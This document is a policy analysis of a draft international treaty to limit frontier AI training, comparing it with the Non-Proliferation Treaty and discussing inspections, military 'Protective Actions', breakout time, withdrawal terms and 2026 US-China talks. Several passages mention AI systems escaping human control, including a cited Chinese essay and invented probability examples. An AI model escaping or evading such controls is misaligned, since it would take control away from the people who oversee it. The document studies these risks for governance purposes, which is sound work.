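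Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The nuclear powers have cut the world's stock of warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty has disarmed. In 2017, states frustrated by this negotiated a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, but no nuclear-armed state has signed it.

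NPT members meet every five years to review the treaty. In April and May 2026, diplomats from 130 states met for four weeks in New York but failed to agree on an eight-page document, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). An important obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused and objected that the document no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which had been under international inspection.

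The 11th NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to end without agreement. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on weapons in the Middle East, and Russia had objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called the latest failure "disastrous for this regime". In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) notes that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue. He thinks future ones should not focus on such issues, even if they cannot ignore them. The treaty's obligations remain in force, and the members in New York still expressed general support for them. But the failures show how easily an unrelated conflict can stop a large group of states from updating an agreement they all say they want.

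The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this kind of deadlock by giving most members no say in amendments. It provides for a conference of all parties every three years, but an amendment takes effect for everyone as soon as the Executive Council agrees. A member could therefore be bound by rules it never accepted. Under the NPT, by contrast, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

In another respect the AI draft is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because nobody may train models above the limit, whereas the treaty let the five nuclear powers go on building bombs. But countries that had trained powerful models before the agreement took effect could keep using them, so its start date would create two classes of country, much as the treaty's cutoff of 1 January 1967 does. This division would matter a great deal if the old models could already break into other governments'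 computers, but less if they were harmless and lost their value over time.

### Paying for restraint

The NPT's promise of peaceful technology gave states a reason to join, but it also spread some of the ability to make weapons. A country that learns to enrich uranium for power stations has learned most of what it needs to enrich uranium for bombs. India, which never joined, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

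AI could be easier to share safely than nuclear reactors, which are hard to take back. A company can let a hospital in Nairobi use a model over the internet without handing over the weights, and can stop the service if Kenya breaks the agreement. Some benefits of AI, such as new medicines, better crops or a share of AI companies' profits, also carry little danger by themselves. Access to general models is riskier, because customers can distil them or use the service for forbidden research. A provider would have to watch for both, and foreign governments might not want an American company watching how their ministries use AI.

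The provider's ability to cut off the service makes the benefit useful as an incentive, but it also makes the recipient dependent on the provider, who might use that power in a trade dispute. Recipients will therefore prefer benefits that nobody can take back, such as their own chips or copies of the weights, and these are the riskiest to share. A joint fund that pays out money under rules no single country can change might be a reasonable compromise, although recipients could spend the money on a covert project as well as on hospitals.

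Scher and colleagues mainly use access to chips as the incentive to join. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while non-members could buy neither chips nor the machines that make them. Chip sales to members would normally be approved, but sales of chipmaking equipment would not, because a country might join, build factories and then leave. Chips usually last only a few years, so a country that left with only chips would soon fall behind. If these incentives were too weak, members could also stop non-members from renting chips or using AI models over the internet.

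Such benefits would probably be enough for small states but not for the leader's main rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values world dominance at ten times its country's annual output. If it cheats, it has an 80% chance of being caught and losing AI benefits worth 2% of output a year for 20 years. Its expected loss is 0.8 × 20 × 2%, or 32% of a year's output. A small state with a 0.1% chance of achieving dominance through a covert project would expect to gain only 1% of a year's output, so it should comply. A great power with a 10% chance would expect to gain a full year's output, about three times its expected loss.

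Offering benefits could help bring most of the world into an agreement, but the United States and China would have to be persuaded on security grounds. Each would need to believe that the other had also stopped, and that a covert project would be more likely to bring sabotage or disaster than dominance. There is still a good case for offering benefits to smaller states, which might otherwise host a rival's hidden data centres.

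### Gibbons's objection

People who want to develop AI faster have also used the nuclear comparison. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and the US energy secretary has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites both as examples of an analogy that is misdirecting policy. Gibbons thinks the people who use it have given too little thought to who commands the technology, what safety means in each field, and what the comparison implies.

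An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the weapons could kill millions of people within an hour. The heads of AI companies also make enormous decisions almost alone, but the harm comes later, when other people use a released model maliciously. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a powerful and improvable tool to the public. Gibbons finds the analogy useful only for drawing attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. She wants the US government to have time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI.

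Companies pose a serious problem for negotiators of an AI treaty. The nuclear-armed governments that signed the NPT owned their bombs, so they could keep a promise about them by giving orders to their own armed forces. An AI agreement would commit governments to control private companies, some of which publish their models.

The best reply is that a treaty can borrow a procedure without assuming that the technologies are alike. Inspectors could apply the nuclear concept of a significant quantity to chips, for example, even though chips are not plutonium. Negotiators can also borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which deals with private companies whose products have both peaceful and military uses. Its inspectors routinely visit commercial plants. This precedent answers much of the objection about companies, but not the one about release, because a chemical company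 cannot publish a factory for anyone to copy, as an AI company can with a model.

The reply also does not justify talk of a new Manhattan Project, which suggests a race that ends safely once the right country wins. If the danger is losing control of advanced AI, that danger could begin when a country wins.

### How much enforcement an agreement needs

Some supporters of a treaty think leaders who understood the danger would need little enforcement. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each government would prefer to hold back if it expected its rival to do the same. The fear that racing would lead to war might then be enough to make governments comply. The paper contrasts this with Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, in which he called on governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike.

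A small invented example shows when this works. Suppose a government values the outcomes as follows:

- Both sides hold back: 4.
- It races alone: 3.
- Both sides race: 1.
- It holds back while its rival races: 0.

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above 50%, so even a government that wants restraint will race if it distrusts its rival enough. Inspections can raise p. But if the government believes it could control a superintelligence and values racing alone at 5 instead of 3, racing is better however much it trusts its rival, and other governments would need some way to make racing less attractive.

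### What the draft allows

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that suspects a violation first asks the other state for an explanation. That state must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can order a "challenge inspection" of the suspected site, and inspectors must get access within 24 hours. The Council may order up to 20 of these a year in any one country. If it finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger measures.

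These steps could work against most countries, but not against the two most likely to build superintelligence. A challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole Council, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure, has a better default, since an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it. Even so, states seem wary of requesting such inspections, as none did in the convention's first 25 years.

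The draft therefore depends heavily on what governments may do without the Council. Any member may take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that anyone, member or not, is trying to build superintelligence. These include sabotaging the project by cyberattack, seizing chips, and destroying data centres by military force. Except in an emergency, members must first try milder measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

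The draft also sets limits on these actions:

- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and avoid harming civilians where practical.
- The attacker must publicly explain what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop.
- It may not use the attack to annex territory or overthrow a government.
- It must stop once the project has ended.

Other members promise not to treat such an action as aggression or retaliate for it. The Council reviews every action afterwards, but its decisions must be unanimous, so either the United States or China could block condemnation of its own attack.

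Scher and colleagues argue that treaties often leave such threats implicit, and that stating them openly strengthens deterrence and reduces abuse. They base the right to act on self-defence under the UN Charter. That is a bold reading, since the Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would extend this only to an attack that is about to happen. Training a model may be extremely dangerous without being an attack, and a country that never joined the treaty has not agreed to accept airstrikes.

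### What has worked before

Export controls are the easiest response because governments can apply them before anyone breaks a rule. They work best when only a few countries make an essential product, as is still true of the best AI chips. But they only slow a rival, and they encourage it to make the product itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it may buy, as it tries to build its own chip industry. He thinks that industry is probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

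Sanctions put pressure on a state, but slowly. The UN Security Council first imposed them on Iran in 2006, and the agreement that limited its nuclear programme came nine years later. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. The Security Council would also be of little use against the five countries that can veto its resolutions.

Sabotage and force can act faster, with mixed results. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and better-hidden programme. In June 2025 Israel attacked many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and American aircraft followed nine days later. Less than a year later, the attacks helped prevent agreement at the NPT conference. Force may delay a project but weaken the treaty it was meant to enforce, particularly if the target had admitted inspectors who had given the attackers a better idea of where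 to aim.

AI projects may be easier to set back than nuclear ones, since large data centres stand above ground and need a constant supply of electricity. But copies of a model can survive a strike, and even a successful strike on a nuclear-armed country could be a disaster.

### Breakout time

Nuclear negotiators usually measure breakout time as how long a country would need to make enough material for one bomb. The 2015 agreement with Iran was meant to lengthen it from two or three months to about a year. For AI, it ends when the forbidden capability exists. Enforcement can succeed only if

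breakout time > time to detect + time to decide + time to stop the project.

If governments need 60 days to notice a project, 20 to agree on a response and 10 to carry it out, they can stop only projects that take more than 90 days.

In the draft, a state has five days to answer an accusation and another 24 hours to admit inspectors, so six days could pass even if the Council decided instantly. On the same assumptions as before, 500,000 hidden H100s would need about six days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit. A government that started such a run when it was accused could finish it about when it had to admit inspectors.

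One illegal run would probably not produce a superintelligence, which might take many experiments and larger runs. Breakout time could be months or years, but nobody knows, and it would be shorter if AI systems did the research. A cautious government might feel it had to act at the first clear violation, before it knew how much time was left.

The parties could lengthen breakout time, perhaps to a decade or more, by dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. That would give diplomacy and sanctions time to work, but it would also end most of today's AI services. A less disruptive option is to shorten the time needed to detect and respond to a violation by agreeing in advance which evidence would trigger an inspection and keeping inspectors permanently on site.

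Withdrawal needs its own rules because it can be a legal way to break out. A member of the NPT may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its "supreme interests". North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In 2003 it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice.

The draft AI agreement would require a state to give a year's notice before leaving. During that year, the state would have to hand over or permanently disable its large clusters of chips and its chipmaking equipment, and it could still face attack after leaving. These terms discourage leaving, but they might also lead a government that has decided to race to cheat instead, since giving notice would mean surrendering its computers. Scher and colleagues also suggest stronger guarantees, much like Plan A's, such as mutual off switches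 for data centres or chips whose licences several countries must keep renewing.

### When enforcement starts a war

A threat deters only if others believe someone would carry it out. Suppose an American president learns of a suspected Chinese superintelligence project. The evidence is 70% likely to be right, the project is 50% likely to succeed if left alone, and the resulting system is 50% likely to escape control. A strike would have a 60% chance of preventing that escape. It would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 10 percentage points. If nuclear war would be equally bad, the strike makes sense only if it has less than a 10% chance of starting one.

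A president who put the chance of escape at 5% would accept only about a 1% risk of war, and might never strike. China would know this, so leaders' public statements about the danger affect whether their threats are believable. A president who also feared Chinese dominance might accept a higher risk, but China might then conclude that the United States wanted to protect its lead.

The figures are invented, and a real president could only guess at them. The United States might reassure China more quickly that an attack had a limited purpose by accepting the same vulnerability itself. The draft treaty is meant to do this by giving every member the same right to act. In practice, few members could attack an American or Chinese data centre, and a small country might find that the right to use force belonged mainly to the countries that had written the treaty.

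### Washington and Shenzhen

The United States and China have not reached the point where enforcement would matter. At a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would next meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War's "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what the governments would tell each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

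Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that these measures are not arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between the two countries, and nobody would verify or enforce them. She considers them confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and help them communicate, so they are less likely to stumble into conflict. She is clearly right about the September measures. They serve neither non-monopolisation nor prevention, although Scher and colleagues would begin with similar steps and move on to limits later.

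The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military actions by itself. The agreement broadens one from 2024, in which Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the account by China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention the military agreement. The agreement would still allow each government to build a superintelligence, as long as people made that government's military decisions.

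*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the United States and China left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

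### The American and Chinese positions

Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent argues that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says people are using in cyberattacks. A lead offers some protection because better models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. It could also give American developers time to slow down at a critical moment. A lead would help prevent a Chinese monopoly, but it would not prevent an American one or the capability itself.

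China's official position is closer to non-monopolisation. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which in practice include American export controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China suggested basing in Shanghai. Poorer countries have good reason to welcome such a body, and so does China, which is behind in computing power and would gain influence as the host.

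Recent Chinese warnings point towards preventing the capability. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the essay was not a negotiating offer, and Xi's call for human control did not specify a level of capability that countries should not reach.

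The two Chinese positions can conflict, because an organisation that spread advanced AI widely would create more places where someone could lose control of it. The positions are compatible if countries share the benefits of safe systems and jointly forbid dangerous ones, much as the NPT combines access to civilian reactors with a ban on new nuclear-armed states. American negotiators could test whether China wants such an arrangement by offering easier access to chips in monitored data centres in return for a verified limit on training. The offer will become less valuable to China each year if Chinese chipmakers catch up.

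### What the companies would accept

Several AI companies now say they want to slow down. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development. Governments could use such tools either to prevent a monopoly, by keeping rivals moving at the same speed, or to prevent the capability, by stopping everyone at a limit.

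In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* described legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

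Amodei opposes a general pause, so his plan would not prevent superintelligence, except where the government blocked a particular training run. It would mainly make the approach to superintelligence safer, and the waiting period would slow the feedback loop through which AI might speed up its own development. The plan does little to prevent a monopoly. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Companies already at the frontier could afford evaluators more easily than a new competitor could, but that is more a reason to adjust the rules for smaller developers than to have none.

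The larger difficulty is that an American law would not slow Chinese companies. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the American lead was about six months. If it still is, two 90-day waits or three 60-day waits would use it up, assuming that each wait delayed American progress by its full length and Chinese companies kept going. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. But an American company that released several much stronger models a year would soon need China to wait too in order to keep its lead.
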